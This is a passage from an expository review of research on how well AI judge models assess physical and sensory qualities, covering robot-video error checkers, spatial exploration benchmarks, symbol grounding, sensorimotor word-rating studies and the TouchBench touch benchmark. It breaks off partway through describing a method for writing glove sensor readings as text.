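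If a specialised program can find an error in a video that a judge model misses, the evidence must have been in the video. Le Thien, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built two such programs for generated videos of robots in *RoboWorM*. Developers use these videos to train robots and test plans, so a robot could learn something false from a video in which a robot arm changes length.

One of the programs, KIVA, estimates the position of the robot's joints in three dimensions from each frame. The distance between two joints on the same rigid part should never change, so the program computes

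rigidity error = |estimated distance − known length|.

If a 30-centimetre section of arm appears 34 centimetres long in one frame, the error is 4 centimetres. KIVA also looks for jumps in the joints' acceleration. Because its estimates are imperfect even for real footage, it compares both results with those from real videos. The other program, RIGIS, checks whether views of one scene from several cameras fit together as a single three-dimensional space.

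KIVA scored 73.5 percent at spotting errors that people had marked, compared with 58.4 percent for the best judge model. On consistency between cameras, RIGIS had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, compared with 0.33 for the best judge model. The judge models included Gemini 3.6 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Plus.

The comparison somewhat favors KIVA, which uses the robot's dimensions and a cut-off that the researchers set for each type of robot using human labels. The judge models had no such adjustment. But the gap on camera consistency is large, which suggests that the judges fail to use geometric evidence in the pictures. The programs cannot check contact between objects, soft materials or the effects of force, so they would not help judge a film of a hand pressing a pillow.

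In *Bootstrapping Video Interaction Generation with Synthetic State Transitions*, Jang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older judge. They asked it to rate four qualities of 1,146 generated videos of interactions, such as a person folding paper, and compared its ratings with people's.

| Quality | Correlation with people |
|---|---|
| The interaction is clearly visible | 0.54 |
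| The interaction causes the change in the object | 0.49 |
| The movement is physically plausible | 0.37 |
| The video flows without cuts or distortions | 0.31 |

Agreement was weakest on the two qualities that depend most on how the picture changes from moment to moment. A powerful model also failed to reliably detect abrupt scene changes, which a person would easily notice. The researchers instead trained a small detector on ordinary clips with cuts, fades and jumps inserted.

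They also combined Gemini's ratings with measurements from specialised video models to separate good videos from bad. The chance that a randomly chosen good video would score above a randomly chosen bad one rose from 71 to 77 percent. The improvement is modest, but it again shows that the videos contained evidence the judge had not used.

### A judge that matched experts better than they matched each other

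One result looks much more favourable. In *WorldSolver*, Jiang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) asked coding models to write programs that simulate physical events, such as a cube dropping into water. GPT-5.6 Sol judged the resulting videos, and its scores correlated with experts' scores at 0.73, compared with 0.62 between two experts who rated the same videos.

A judge can do better than a second expert because that expert's ratings also contain errors. Suppose each expert's rating is a shared impression plus random error of their own. If two experts correlate at 0.624, the unrounded figure, then a judge that measured the shared impression perfectly would correlate with a single expert at

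√0.624 = 0.79.

The judge's 0.73 is close to that limit. Its own random error was small because the researchers averaged its five scores for each video.

The comparison between the two correlations is less certain because only 40 videos had ratings from more than one expert. A rough 95 percent confidence interval for the experts' agreement is 0.39 to 0.78, so the judge may agree with the experts no more than they agree with each other, which would still be a good result.

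Several features of the study made agreement easier than in the physics test by Zhang, Jing and colleagues:

- The experts did not judge the full video. They saw the same selected frames as the judge, so both lost whatever happened in between.
- Each video came with four specific criteria. For the falling cube, one was that its entry should produce a visible splash and push down the water around it.
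- The videos varied widely in quality. Some simulations were convincing, while in others almost nothing moved or the whole structure collapsed. Large differences like these raise a correlation, because even a crude judge can put the extremes in the right order.

The result is good evidence that a recent model can check still frames against a clear list about as well as an expert, but it doesn't show that the model perceives motion as a viewer does.

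Jiang and colleagues also used a separate program, rather than the judge, to check the physics. Each simulation recorded quantities such as positions, speeds and forces at every step, and the program checked them against physical laws. In one task, a sheet of cloth fell onto a sharp edge. Two simulations got fairly similar scores for appearance, but in one the cloth had passed through the obstacle and parts of it had turned inside out, which was hard to see in the frames.

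The numerical checks had the opposite weakness. In one simulation, air was supposed to turn a wind turbine. The rotor barely moved, but the simulation received a perfect physics score because almost nothing happened that could break a physical law. The visual judge detected that the expected motion was missing. Using both kinds of check is clearly better than using either one alone for simulated scenes, but an ordinary film has no record of the forces that the numerical checks need.

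### Reading a layout and finding it out

To judge a layout, a model may have to read the positions of objects from pictures it is given, or it may have to move around until it finds a view that shows the answer. Many tests of spatial understanding cover only the first task. VSI-Bench, for example, uses fixed video of indoor scenes.

*ESI-BENCH* (Hong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared the two using 3,081 questions about simulated rooms. In one condition, the model saw a single picture from its starting point. In another, it could take up to 30 steps to walk around, turn and handle objects before it answered. In a third, it received pictures taken along a route that the researchers knew would reveal the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for GPT-5 and for people on five kinds of question.

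| Question | GPT-5, first view only | GPT-5, choosing views | GPT-5, ideal views | People, choosing views | People, ideal views |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What a rigid container can hold | 45.0 | 42.5 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 100 |
| Scenes with transparent materials | 30.3 | 66.1 | 96.3 | 93.6 | 97.2 |
| Whether objects touch | 40.0 | 64.2 | 90.0 | 88.3 | 90.8 |
| Counting partly hidden objects | 3.3 | 13.3 | 56.7 | 53.3 | 76.7 |
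| The shape several objects form | 25.3 | 26.0 | 26.0 | 74.3 | 86.3 |

On the first three kinds of question, GPT-5 was nearly as good as people when it had the ideal views. It did far worse when it had to find them, while people lost only a few points. With transparent materials, GPT-5's score fell by 30 points and people's fell by less than four. The other model in the study, Gemini 3.1, explored better in some cases. On containers, it scored 67.5 percent when it chose the views, still well below the 97.5 percent it reached with ideal ones.

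Giving the models more pictures did not work as well as giving them better ones. With 30 views from a random route, accuracy was often about the same as with one picture, or lower. On questions about distance, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 53.9 percent with one picture to 49.1 percent with 30.

Hong and colleagues attribute much of the difference to how people and models explore. People looked for views that could prove their first guess wrong, and became less confident when the evidence was ambiguous. Models tended to keep moving in the same direction and to stop early. In one case, a model deciding whether an object was a cupboard or a piano guessed "cupboard", backed away and moved left. It never found a view that could have corrected the guess, and it gave the wrong answer with more confidence than before.

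On the question about shapes, however, GPT-5 could not tell whether three objects formed an equilateral triangle even from the best position. Part of the difficulty seems to be extracting exact positions from pictures. Gemini scored 27.5 percent on these questions from the first picture, but 70.8 percent when the researchers gave it a description of the scene built from the simulator's exact coordinates. When another program estimated the geometry from pictures, the poor reconstruction lowered Gemini's score to 9.9 percent, below its score from the first picture alone.

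A judge model normally cannot ask for another angle, so its verdict on a layout depends heavily on the angle the photographer chose. For example, given a side view, a model may judge whether a pillow touches the back of a display case about as well as a person would. Given only a front view, both would be guessing, but the model would be more likely to sound sure.

### Rough positions and exact ones

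Even with a suitable picture, knowing roughly where things are is different from knowing precisely. *Embodied3DBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on about 21,000 questions about simulated tabletop scenes with a robot. Some were about coarse relations, such as whether a book was to the left or right of a toy. Others required exact locations, such as the best point to grip a toy bus or the path a hand should follow to put a watch on a dressing table.

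The models were fairly strong on coarse spatial relations but unreliable on grip points and paths. A model that correctly places a mug in front of a kettle may still be unable to identify the handle's position or direction. A judge can therefore more safely conclude that "the robot is reaching towards the mug" than that "the robot is about to take the mug by its handle".

The gripping scores may count some sensible answers as wrong. The official answer was the position of the robot's gripper when it closed in one simulated run, but an object can often be picked up in several ways. The researchers also generated another 1.3 million questions and answers of the same kind, and a model trained on them improved significantly at these tasks.

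## How much of touch, smell and movement can be learned from words?

People write a great deal about how things feel, smell and move, so a language model can learn from text that velvet is smooth, coffee is bitter and a crate of books is heavy. This knowledge may let a model predict much of what people would say, but it can't replace a missing recording. Philosophers and psychologists were arguing about how much words can teach about the senses long before language models existed, and they can now use the models to test it.

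### A dictionary that explains words with words

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words only in other Chinese words. Every definition leads to more unknown symbols. A person who already speaks another language might manage it by drawing on that language and on experience of the world, as codebreakers have with ancient scripts. Harnad thinks someone with no first language could never do it.

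Harnad's solution is to connect some words directly to the senses. A person who looks at horses forms internal copies of the patterns they cast on the eye, and can compare these copies to tell how alike two horses are. The person also learns which features distinguish horses from mules and donkeys, and attaches the word "horse" to those features. People can then learn other words from definitions, so someone who knows "pillow" and "long" from experience can learn "bolster" from a sentence. In this scheme, both relative judgments ("which is softer?") and absolute ones ("is this soft?") start from sensory input.

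Harnad was criticising programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, as *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out. Language models are neural networks. Harnad did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and even proposed using them to learn the features that link words to objects, so his argument doesn't apply directly to language models. But he meant these networks to learn those features from sensory input. A model trained only on text is in much the same position as the reader of the dictionary.

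*Grounded Cognition* (Barsalou, 2008) argues that human thinking relies on the brain's systems for perception and action, and rejects the traditional view that it is computation on abstract symbols, separate from those systems. On the grounded view, seeing, stroking and running from dogs leaves traces in those systems, and thinking about a dog partly replays them. Many researchers accept that such replays happen but doubt that they are central to thinking. If they are central, a learner with no senses should have a poorer concept of a dog than a person has, however much it reads.

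### What people blind from birth know about colour

The main human evidence that language can teach sensory concepts comes from people born with little or no sight. According to studies cited by Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, these people represent colour concepts much as sighted people do. They can't have learned this by looking, so language must have taught them a good part of it.

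Evidence from blind people only partly shows what can be learned from words alone. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge* that blind people also learn about shape, texture and size, but they can touch and hear things, which a language model cannot. Colour is a cleaner test because touch and hearing give no access to it. In a 2019 experiment by Kim and others, blind participants had considerably more difficulty than sighted ones in grouping and sorting animals by colour. Words seem to teach people a good deal about how colours relate to each other, but they teach less reliably which animal has which colour.

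Language models differ from blind people in how much they read as well as in which senses they lack. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that the training text of a model like GPT-3 would take a person 20,000 years to read. A model may therefore learn facts about colour or touch that come up too rarely in ordinary conversation for a person to learn them from words. Almost nobody grows up without a sense of touch, so language models are the most practical way to test what words alone can teach about it.

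### Six kinds of sensation, described in text

An early test had encouraging results. In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate how similar two stimuli were, from 0 to 1. Each prompt gave written specifications of the stimuli, such as the six-character codes that web pages use for colours, and three example pairs with human ratings. The table shows the best model's correlation with human data for each kind of sensation.

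| Sensation | Stimuli | Best model | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 25 tones | GPT-4 | 0.92 |
| Loudness | 8 tones | GPT-3.5 | 0.89 |
| Colour | 14 colours | GPT-4 | 0.84 |
| Consonants | Recorded speech sounds | GPT-4 | 0.57 |
| Taste | 10 flavours | GPT-3.5 | 0.54 |
| Timbre | 12 musical instruments | GPT-3.5 | 0.42 |

The study did not test touch or smell.

GPT-4's correlation of 0.57 for consonants is close to the human level, since two groups of people would correlate with each other at only about 0.63. For pitch, the human figure is 0.95. The researchers could not make this comparison for taste or timbre because those data came from older studies, so it is unclear how much of the shortfall on those two comes from the models.

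The three highest correlations are for sensations that a number describes well. A tone's frequency specifies its pitch, so a model can do well by checking how close two frequencies are. But comparing numbers doesn't fully explain the results. People hear tones an octave apart as more alike than tones closer in frequency, and the models' ratings also peaked at the octave. For colours, GPT-4's correlation was still 0.79 when it received names such as "amber" and "azure" instead of codes, and 0.53 when it received only the words that people associated with each colour.

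Pictures of the colours gave a correlation of 0.77, slightly lower than the correlation for the codes. The pictures were at a slight disadvantage, because the model rated each pair only once and saw no examples. Still, the result shows that for simple patches of colour, text can give a model nearly everything it needs to predict people's similarity ratings.

Taste is the closest of the six to touch and smell, since the flavours had names but no convenient numbers. People had tasted substances such as salt, sugar, quinine and artificial sweetener and tried to identify them. The researchers converted their mistakes into a similarity score:

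s = √[(p_xy × p_yx) / (p_xx × p_yy)].

p_xy is how often people given x call it y, and p_xx is how often they name x correctly. Suppose people given sugar call it "sweetener" 30 percent of the time and "sugar" 60 percent of the time, while people given sweetener call it "sugar" 20 percent of the time and "sweetener" 50 percent of the time. The similarity is then √((0.30 × 0.20) / (0.60 × 0.50)) ≈ 0.45. A correlation of 0.54 with such scores means that GPT-3.5's ratings account for about 29 percent of the variation between pairs (0.54²), so the model had clearly learned something about which flavours people confuse but missed most of the pattern.

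### How strongly a word evokes a sense

Xu and colleagues ran a much larger test that did include touch and smell. They used norms, which are large sets of ratings that psychologists collect for individual words. For the Glasgow norms, 829 people rated words on qualities such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine they are. For the Lancaster norms, 3,500 people rated how strongly they experience a concept through each of six senses (sight, hearing, touch, taste, smell and sensations inside the body) and through actions with each of five parts of the body. The Lancaster scale runs from 0 (no experience) to 5.

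The researchers asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, and Google's PaLM and Gemini to rate the words, using nearly the same instructions. About 4,442 words appeared in both sets of norms. When asked how strongly they experienced a word, the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers had to ask instead how strongly "human beings" experience it. The task therefore became an explicit prediction of what people would say.

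All four models date from 2023 and are now very old. For each quality, the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people and how well those people agreed with one another. In 16 of the 28 comparisons for non-sensory qualities (seven qualities for each of four models), there was no good evidence that the model agreed with people less well than they agreed with one another. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for the parts of the body.

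GPT-4 accounts for all six successes on the senses and the body, so these totals don't show how much the models differ. The table shows Cohen's d, which here is the gap between human and model agreement in standard deviations. Zero means the model agreed with people as well as people agreed with each other, and a negative number means it agreed better.

| Quality | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | PaLM | Gemini |
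|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | −0.61 | −0.79 | −0.17 | −0.49 |
| Sight | 1.44 | −0.47 | 2.10 | 1.79 |
| Touch | 1.25 | −0.43 | 3.98 | 3.84 |
| Taste | 2.79 | 0.05 | 5.46 | 5.03 |
| Smell | 2.26 | 0.30 | 4.85 | 4.22 |
| Action with hand or arm | 1.16 | −0.40 | 2.19 | 1.85 |
| Action with head | 0.29 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 1.14 |

In the study, GPT-4 could already predict ratings of touch as well as another person could. Its average ratings for touch correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with 0.93 for pleasantness. The study's title says that models without grounding do not recover the sensory and motor features of concepts, which is a fair description of three of the models but not of GPT-4's touch ratings.

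Xu and colleagues also compared how close the ratings place words to each other. "Pasta" and "roses" may both score high for smell, for example, but their ratings for taste and appearance put "pasta" closer to "noodles". For the two OpenAI models, agreement on this structure was only 0.01 to 0.03 lower for the senses than for non-sensory qualities, but 0.20 to 0.22 lower for the parts of the body. For the two Google models, agreement was more than 0.2 lower for both the senses and the parts of the body, with no clear difference between the two.

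The Lancaster norms record how strongly people experience something through each sense, not what the sensation is like. Velvet and sandpaper should both get a high touch rating, though they feel very different. A model could predict every rating correctly without knowing that velvet is smoother. The norms also leave out proprioception, the sense of the body's position and movement, although they do ask about actions with the hand or the torso.

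### Did training on pictures help?

GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on images as well as text, while the older models GPT-3.5 and PaLM were trained only on text. Xu and colleagues used this difference to estimate what images add. They first measured how closely each quality is connected to sight in people's ratings. How easy a word is to imagine, for example, correlates with sight at 0.69, while taste correlates at only 0.01. They then found that the newer model in each pair had improved most on the qualities closest to sight. Closeness to sight accounted for 70 percent of the variation in improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and 26 percent from PaLM to Gemini. Touch is among the qualities connected to sight, so the researchers suggest that knowledge gained from images may spread to it.

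This is weak evidence that images caused the improvement, because GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways. GPT-4 also improved to match people on taste, which has almost nothing to do with sight. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over the earlier models was no larger for colour (0.15) than for pitch or taste (0.16 each), and they attribute the advantage to richer training on text.

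Yang and colleagues made a better-controlled comparison by pairing text models with vision models built directly on top of them. The models answered 1,400 text-only questions with four options each. They had to pick, for example, the fruit with the roughest skin (pineapple), the food least likely to taste bitter (corn), and the thing with the most distinct fragrance (rose tea). The best of the 30 models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 69 percent, compared with 86 percent for people.

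| Text model | Score | Vision model built on it | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 38.3% | LLaVA-1.6-Vicuna-7B | 41.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.0% | LLaVA-1.6-Mistral-7B | 45.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 49.4% | Qwen2-VL-7B | 51.0% |
| Qwen2-72B | 62.3% | Qwen2-VL-72B | 63.9% |

The vision models were ahead in all four pairs, but by only 2.3 points on average, and Yang and colleagues conclude that these models have no clear advantage. The researchers also tested whether a model's internal representation of a word such as "small" was closer to "little" than to "big". On that test, the vision models did about as well as their text-only counterparts or worse, and BERT, a small text-only model from 2018, had the best overall score.

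Surprisingly, models did worse on the questions about sight than on those about the other senses. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, correctly answered 71 percent of the questions about hearing, touch, taste and smell, but only 38 percent of the visual ones. People scored 88 and 85 percent, respectively. Many of the visual questions required mental manipulation, such as working out which way the opening of a "7" faces after a rotation, while the touch questions mostly asked for facts that people write down, such as that pineapples are rough. The gap therefore doesn't mean that the model knew more about touch than about sight.

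### Newer models rate the senses well

By 2026, most of the sensory gap in word ratings had closed. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they related each of 751 nouns to 14 qualities, including colour, touch and emotion. The table shows correlations with human ratings for six of the models. The sensory score averages five qualities: colour, visual form, sound, touch, and taste and smell together.

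| Model | Senses | Self-motion |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.87 | 0.39 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.85 | 0.43 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.33 | 0.69 |

Ratings from two groups of people would correlate at about 0.87 on average across all 14 qualities, so the leading models predict sensory ratings about as well as one can expect. Model size made a large difference. The correlation for Google's Gemma 3 rose from −0.09 with 4 billion parameters to 0.70 with 27 billion.

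The same models did much worse when they had to come up with the qualities themselves. Chlapanis and colleagues gave them 293 abstract nouns, such as "justice", and asked for four properties or situations that each noun brought to mind. The researchers sorted the answers into sensory and motor experience, inner states and emotion, social content, and word association. For each category, they checked whether models and people used it for the same nouns. The best correlation between models and people was 0.38, compared with 0.97 between groups of people. Models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models did no better.

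The two tasks used different words, but on the 93 words they shared, models still did better at rating, where they reached 78 percent of the human level, than at listing, where they reached 32 percent. Models were better at listing properties for concrete nouns in a second set, but their best correlation was still 0.53, compared with 0.92 for people.

A judge model usually answers a specific question, so the rating task is closer to what it does. The listing task becomes relevant when a model also writes the criteria, as in Lin and colleagues' GrowLoop system. A model asked to write a checklist for a comfortable chair might leave out a quality that people would mention at once, although it could rate that quality well if asked. This is a guess, since a chair is not an abstract noun.

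### Teaching a model people's ratings

Some of the poor results may reflect how models use a rating scale more than what they have learned. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on people's Lancaster ratings for 2,358 words and tested it on 1,572 others. After the training, the correlation between its touch ratings and people's rose from 0.32 to 0.83. Agreement on how the words relate to each other rose from 0.19 to 0.72.

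The training added only numbers attached to words, without a sensor or any new experience. The model improved even on words outside the training set, so it must have used something it had already learned, mostly from text. Wu and colleagues say this narrows the "embodiment gap", but the model may simply have learned how people answer this particular question. Before training, its ratings for sight had a correlation of −0.08 with people's, which is hard to explain by the model not knowing what is visible.

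Two further results help to distinguish between these readings. Training on Dutch ratings raised the English touch correlation to 0.77, so the model had learned more than a list of English words. But training on Yang and colleagues' multiple-choice questions raised it only to 0.53 and did not help with hearing, smell or two of the body parts. If training had improved the model's general grasp of the senses, we would expect the improvement to carry over from one kind of question to the other.

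A model may also hold more sensory information internally than its ratings show. Chlapanis and colleagues studied two small Gemma models using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activity into separate features. The models rated sensory qualities poorly, but for most of the 14 qualities, the best feature correlated with people's ratings at between 0.6 and 0.8. The researchers picked each best feature from many candidates, which inflates the correlations, and they call the analysis exploratory.

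### Why ratings of movement lag behind

Models are still weakest on movement in the 2026 ratings, and larger models do not reliably do better. Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the gap they found. People may describe actions less often than sights and sounds, which leaves models less to learn from, or knowledge of action may depend more on having a body. They support the second explanation with evidence that damage to the brain's motor cortex impairs the processing of action words.

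A third possibility is that people agree less about movement. In *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, Trott and Bergen (2026) collected ratings for 112 ambiguous words, each in four sentences, since a "wooden table" and a "data table" evoke different experiences. A typical participant's ratings correlated with the rest of the group's average at 0.64 for the senses, but only 0.47 for actions. GPT-4's correlations with people ranged from 0.45 to 0.75 and were also higher for the senses. Some of its apparent weakness on movement could therefore come from noisier human ratings. But disagreement can't fully explain it, because when Xu and colleagues compared each model with the agreement between people, GPT-4 still fell short on three of the five body parts.

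The fine-tuning experiment counts against the idea that text lacks the information. After training on English ratings, GPT-4o-mini's lowest correlation for any sense or body part was 0.56, for taste, so the correlations for all body parts were higher. Even the Dutch training, which covered only the senses, raised agreement on how words relate to each other in terms of action from 0.11 to 0.35.

The very low movement scores in the 2026 table may be partly due to an ambiguous question. They come from a single quality, "self-motion", which could mean the rater's own movement or the movement of the thing named. Gemma 3 12B scored higher on it than much larger models that beat it on the senses, which is odd if the score measures knowledge of movement. A test with several questions about movement would be more convincing.

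Trott and Bergen also have evidence that text does not contain everything people use to judge what words mean. They tried to predict people's judgments of how related two uses of a word are, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They tested 12 fairly small language models, and for every one, adding the human sensory and action ratings to the model's internal representations improved the predictions. This supports a middle position, in which people draw on both language and bodily experience. The ratings might add less with larger models.

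### Smell and taste

Smell and taste have received less attention than the other senses, and researchers disagree about how much they matter to the meaning of words. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a reply to Xu and colleagues, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) suggest that concepts may include only some kinds of sensory experience. They propose testing this with models that learn from sounds or smells, to see which senses improve predictions of human behaviour. They also ask how far sensory experience can be separated from language, since language may already contain so much of it.

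The evidence on word ratings is mixed. Among the 2023 models, PaLM and Gemini had their largest gaps on taste and smell, while GPT-4 was close to the human level on both. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, taste and smell improved least with training. Taste rose only from 0.36 to 0.56, while touch reached 0.83.

The ratings may explain a model's mediocre correlation for taste or smell. Most words have nothing to do with these senses, and most of their ratings are below 1 on the five-point scale. A rank correlation gives the order of these words as much weight as the order of any others. It is mostly chance whether "justice" scores 0.1 and "carpet" 0.2 for taste or the reverse, but a model that gets the order wrong has a lower correlation. A model could therefore correctly rate lemons and coffee as strong-tasting and still have a mediocre correlation.

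Knowing which foods are bitter also doesn't enable a model to judge a meal. Cookbooks and reviews often mention bitterness by name, but no set of norms records the difference between two cups of coffee made from the same beans when one was brewed for too long. Someone has to taste the coffee, or an instrument has to measure it, before a model can judge it.

### The word "velvet" and a piece of velvet

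The studies of norms all ask about words, and one word covers many objects. A judge that receives only the word "velvet" must give every piece of velvet the same score for touch, whether it is new or worn flat.

Such a judge can still look impressive on a mixed set of items. Call the softness of an item S and its name W. The variation in softness splits into two parts:

Var(S) = Var(E[S | W]) + E[Var(S | W)].

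Average softness differs between names, such as velvet and denim, and softness also varies among items with the same name. A judge given only the name can do no better than rate each item at the average for its name. The correlation between these ratings and true softness is the square root of the share of total variance that comes from differences between the name averages.

Suppose a shop sells many fabrics, and 64 percent of the variation in softness lies between kinds of fabric. If a judge knew the average softness of each kind but nothing about individual pieces, its scores would have a correlation of √0.64 = 0.80 with actual softness. Yet when choosing the softer of two pieces of velvet, it would be right half the time. In a shop that sold only velvet, its scores would all be identical, so the correlation would be undefined.

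Better knowledge of words can raise a judge towards the 0.80 limit but not past it. The progress from GPT-3.5 to the models of 2026 suggests that current models are probably close to that limit for many everyday materials. A test of whether a model can judge touch therefore needs several items with the same name, and people who have felt each one.

A model can learn more from text that describes the individual item. Marjieh and colleagues used colour codes and frequencies, written as text, that were in effect measurements of particular stimuli, so the models could compare two shades of blue. No equally familiar code exists for the feel of a fabric. A seller could write "worn flat, slightly sticky" on the label, and a model could probably use that well, but a person would have to touch the cloth first.

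## Can a camera stand in for the hand?

Handling an object reveals things that looking at it doesn't, such as its weight and how far it gives under pressure. A film of someone else handling it shows some of this, because people lift a heavy box differently and a soft pillow dents. *TouchBench*, from November 2026, is the most direct test of how much a model can learn from such films. Models comparing two objects did fairly well when the answer was visible in the film and no better than chance when it wasn't. Measurements from a sensor glove, written out as text, supplied some of the missing information.

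### Finding out by hand

In *Hand Movements* (1987), Lederman and Klatzky showed that people use different movements to learn about different properties. They called these movements exploratory procedures.

| Property | Movement |
|---|---|
| Texture | Rubbing the surface sideways |
| Hardness | Pressing, poking or squeezing |
| Temperature | Resting the hand on the object |
| Weight | Lifting the object clear of any support and hefting it |
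| Overall shape and size | Closing the hand around it |
| Exact shape | Following its edges |

In their first experiment, blindfolded people felt an object and then chose which of three others matched it best on a named property. The researchers could nearly always use the time people spent on each movement to identify the property they were matching. The main departure from the table was temperature, which people usually judged by closing a hand around the object.

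In the second experiment, 48 students could use only one movement at a time. Pressing was clearly the best way to judge hardness. Students who could only rest a palm on the object did no better than chance on hardness or weight, so a glove that records a hand lying still on a pillow would probably fail to capture the pillow's softness.

People need several hand movements to judge softness. In *Hand explorations are determined by the characteristics of the perceptual space*, Dövencioǧlu, Üstün and colleagues (2022) let 32 people handle materials freely and rate them. The ratings distinguished four qualities: how far a material gives, how sticky or runny it is, how silky or furry its surface is, and whether it consists of loose grains. People mostly pressed sponges and stress balls but ran their fingers through sand. Someone who presses a pillow therefore learns about its filling but little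 about its velvety cover.

People also reach for an object when looking isn't enough. In *Haptic Exploration in the Presence of Vision* (Klatzky and colleagues, 1993), people compared pairs of objects they could see and touch. They often touched the objects when a question about material was difficult, and began to reach sooner than they would have answered by sight. They rarely touched the objects for questions about geometry.

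### What people can see in someone else's hands

A film of someone lifting an object can reveal much about the object's weight. Runeson and Frykholm (1981), in *Visual perception of lifted weight*, showed people videos in which an actor and a box appeared only as 21 bright patches, yet viewers could judge how heavy the box was. Valenti and Costall (1997), in *Visual-Perception of Lifted Weight from Kinematic and Static (Photographic) Displays*, found that viewers were sometimes nearly as accurate as when they lifted the boxes themselves. Viewers could also tell weights apart from photographs of certain moments in the lift.

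People can also see signs of hardness. Viewers in *Effect of Visual Information on Active Touch During Mirror Visual Feedback* could tell three pads apart by watching a hand push them. A finger trembles slightly when it pushes hard, and Ujitoko and Kawabe (2022) found in *Visual estimation of the force applied by another person* that viewers judged force mainly by this tremor. Viewers judged softness mainly by the depth of the dent, but also rated a material softer when the finger was steadier, presumably because a deep dent made with little effort suggests a soft material.

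The tremor can mislead viewers about force. When actors shook their fingers on purpose, the shaking affected viewers' ratings more than the actual force did, even though that force varied from 1 to 3 kilograms. A judge model that copied human viewers would make the same mistake.

The models in *TouchBench* probably could not have used the tremor. They received 32 evenly spaced frames from clips that lasted about five seconds, or roughly 6.4 frames a second. At that rate, the Nyquist limit allows frames to faithfully record only movements that repeat less than about 3.2 times a second, but the shaking that Ujitoko and Kawabe measured repeated 4 to 7 times a second. A person watching the full film would have more information, but the study did not ask people to judge the films, so it is unknown how well they would have done.

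### The same question with the answer hidden

For *TouchBench*, five people handled everyday objects while wearing a camera on the head and a sensor glove on the right hand. The glove had 132 channels that measured pressure and five that measured how far the fingers bent. Another sensor recorded the wrist's orientation. The researchers collected 900 clips of eleven tasks, such as squeezing a ball to find out how inflated it was, testing how tightly someone had screwed on a cap, and telling real fruit from fake.

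Each clip came with an absolute question, such as how tight the cap was. Another 4,102 relative questions each compared two clips, such as which pillow was softer. The researchers sorted the questions by whether the answer was visible on camera. The level of liquid, for example, is visible in a transparent bottle but not in an opaque one. They left 922 comparisons out of the main results because the answer was visible in only one of the two clips.

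Four models answered from the film alone: the small open models InternVL3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5. On comparisons, where chance is 50 percent, they averaged 66.4 percent when the answer was visible and 49.8 percent when it was hidden. On absolute questions, they averaged 65.9 percent when the answer was visible and 50.2 percent when it was hidden.

The visible questions help to rule out the possibility that models scored low on the hidden questions simply because those questions were hard. A model that can identify the fuller of two transparent bottles can interpret the question and compare two clips, so if it fails with opaque bottles, it is most likely because the frames don't contain the answer. The table shows the four models' average accuracy, calculated from their separate scores, on each of the five tasks that had both visible and hidden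 versions.

| Task | Visible | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Which bottle is fuller | 69% | 50% |
| Whether the hand is pressing a gloved or a bare hand | 76% | 41% |
| Phone vibration | 80% | 50% |
| Texture, first pair of materials | 89% | 51% |
| Texture, metal mesh or solid board | 26% | 27% |

Missing information could explain the first four rows but not the last, because the models also failed when the surface was in view. Asked which surface was more like a mesh, they usually chose the solid board. The researchers tried to answer ten of these questions from the frames. They could judge eight, and the official answers to all eight were correct, so the errors came from the models.

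The hidden version of the mesh question may even have contained a usable cue. A model with no information should be right about half the time, but each of the four was right on only 24 to 29 percent of the hidden pairs. They probably detected some difference between the surfaces and then chose the wrong surface. This explanation is tentative, because there were only 49 hidden pairs and some shared clips.

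### Choosing the second clip

When the answer was hidden, the models favored the second clip rather than guessing at random. The second clip was correct in 49 percent of these comparisons, but Claude Sonnet chose it 82 percent of the time, Claude Opus 72 percent, Qwen 71 percent and InternVL 55 percent. On the question about caps, Sonnet chose it 99 percent of the time. The preference was weaker when the frames showed the answer, with the four models choosing the second clip in 45 to 59 percent of comparisons.

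The researchers then showed the four models every pair in both orders, and the models chose the same clip both times for only 32 to 49 percent of hidden pairs.

Sonnet's figure of 32 percent is close to what its preference for the second position would produce alone. It chose the second position 81.6 percent of the time in the original order and 81.1 percent in the reversed order. If it had no information about the objects, it would choose the same clip both times with a probability of about

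0.816 × 0.189 + 0.184 × 0.811 = 0.30.

When asked only once which of two pillows is softer, Sonnet gives a definite answer, but that answer depends mostly on which film came first.

### Writing touch down as text

The researchers' way of giving the models a sense of touch, called Tactile-as-Prompt, needs no new encoder and no training. It has five steps:

1. A program subtracts the glove's resting values from its readings, so that what remains is due to the handling.
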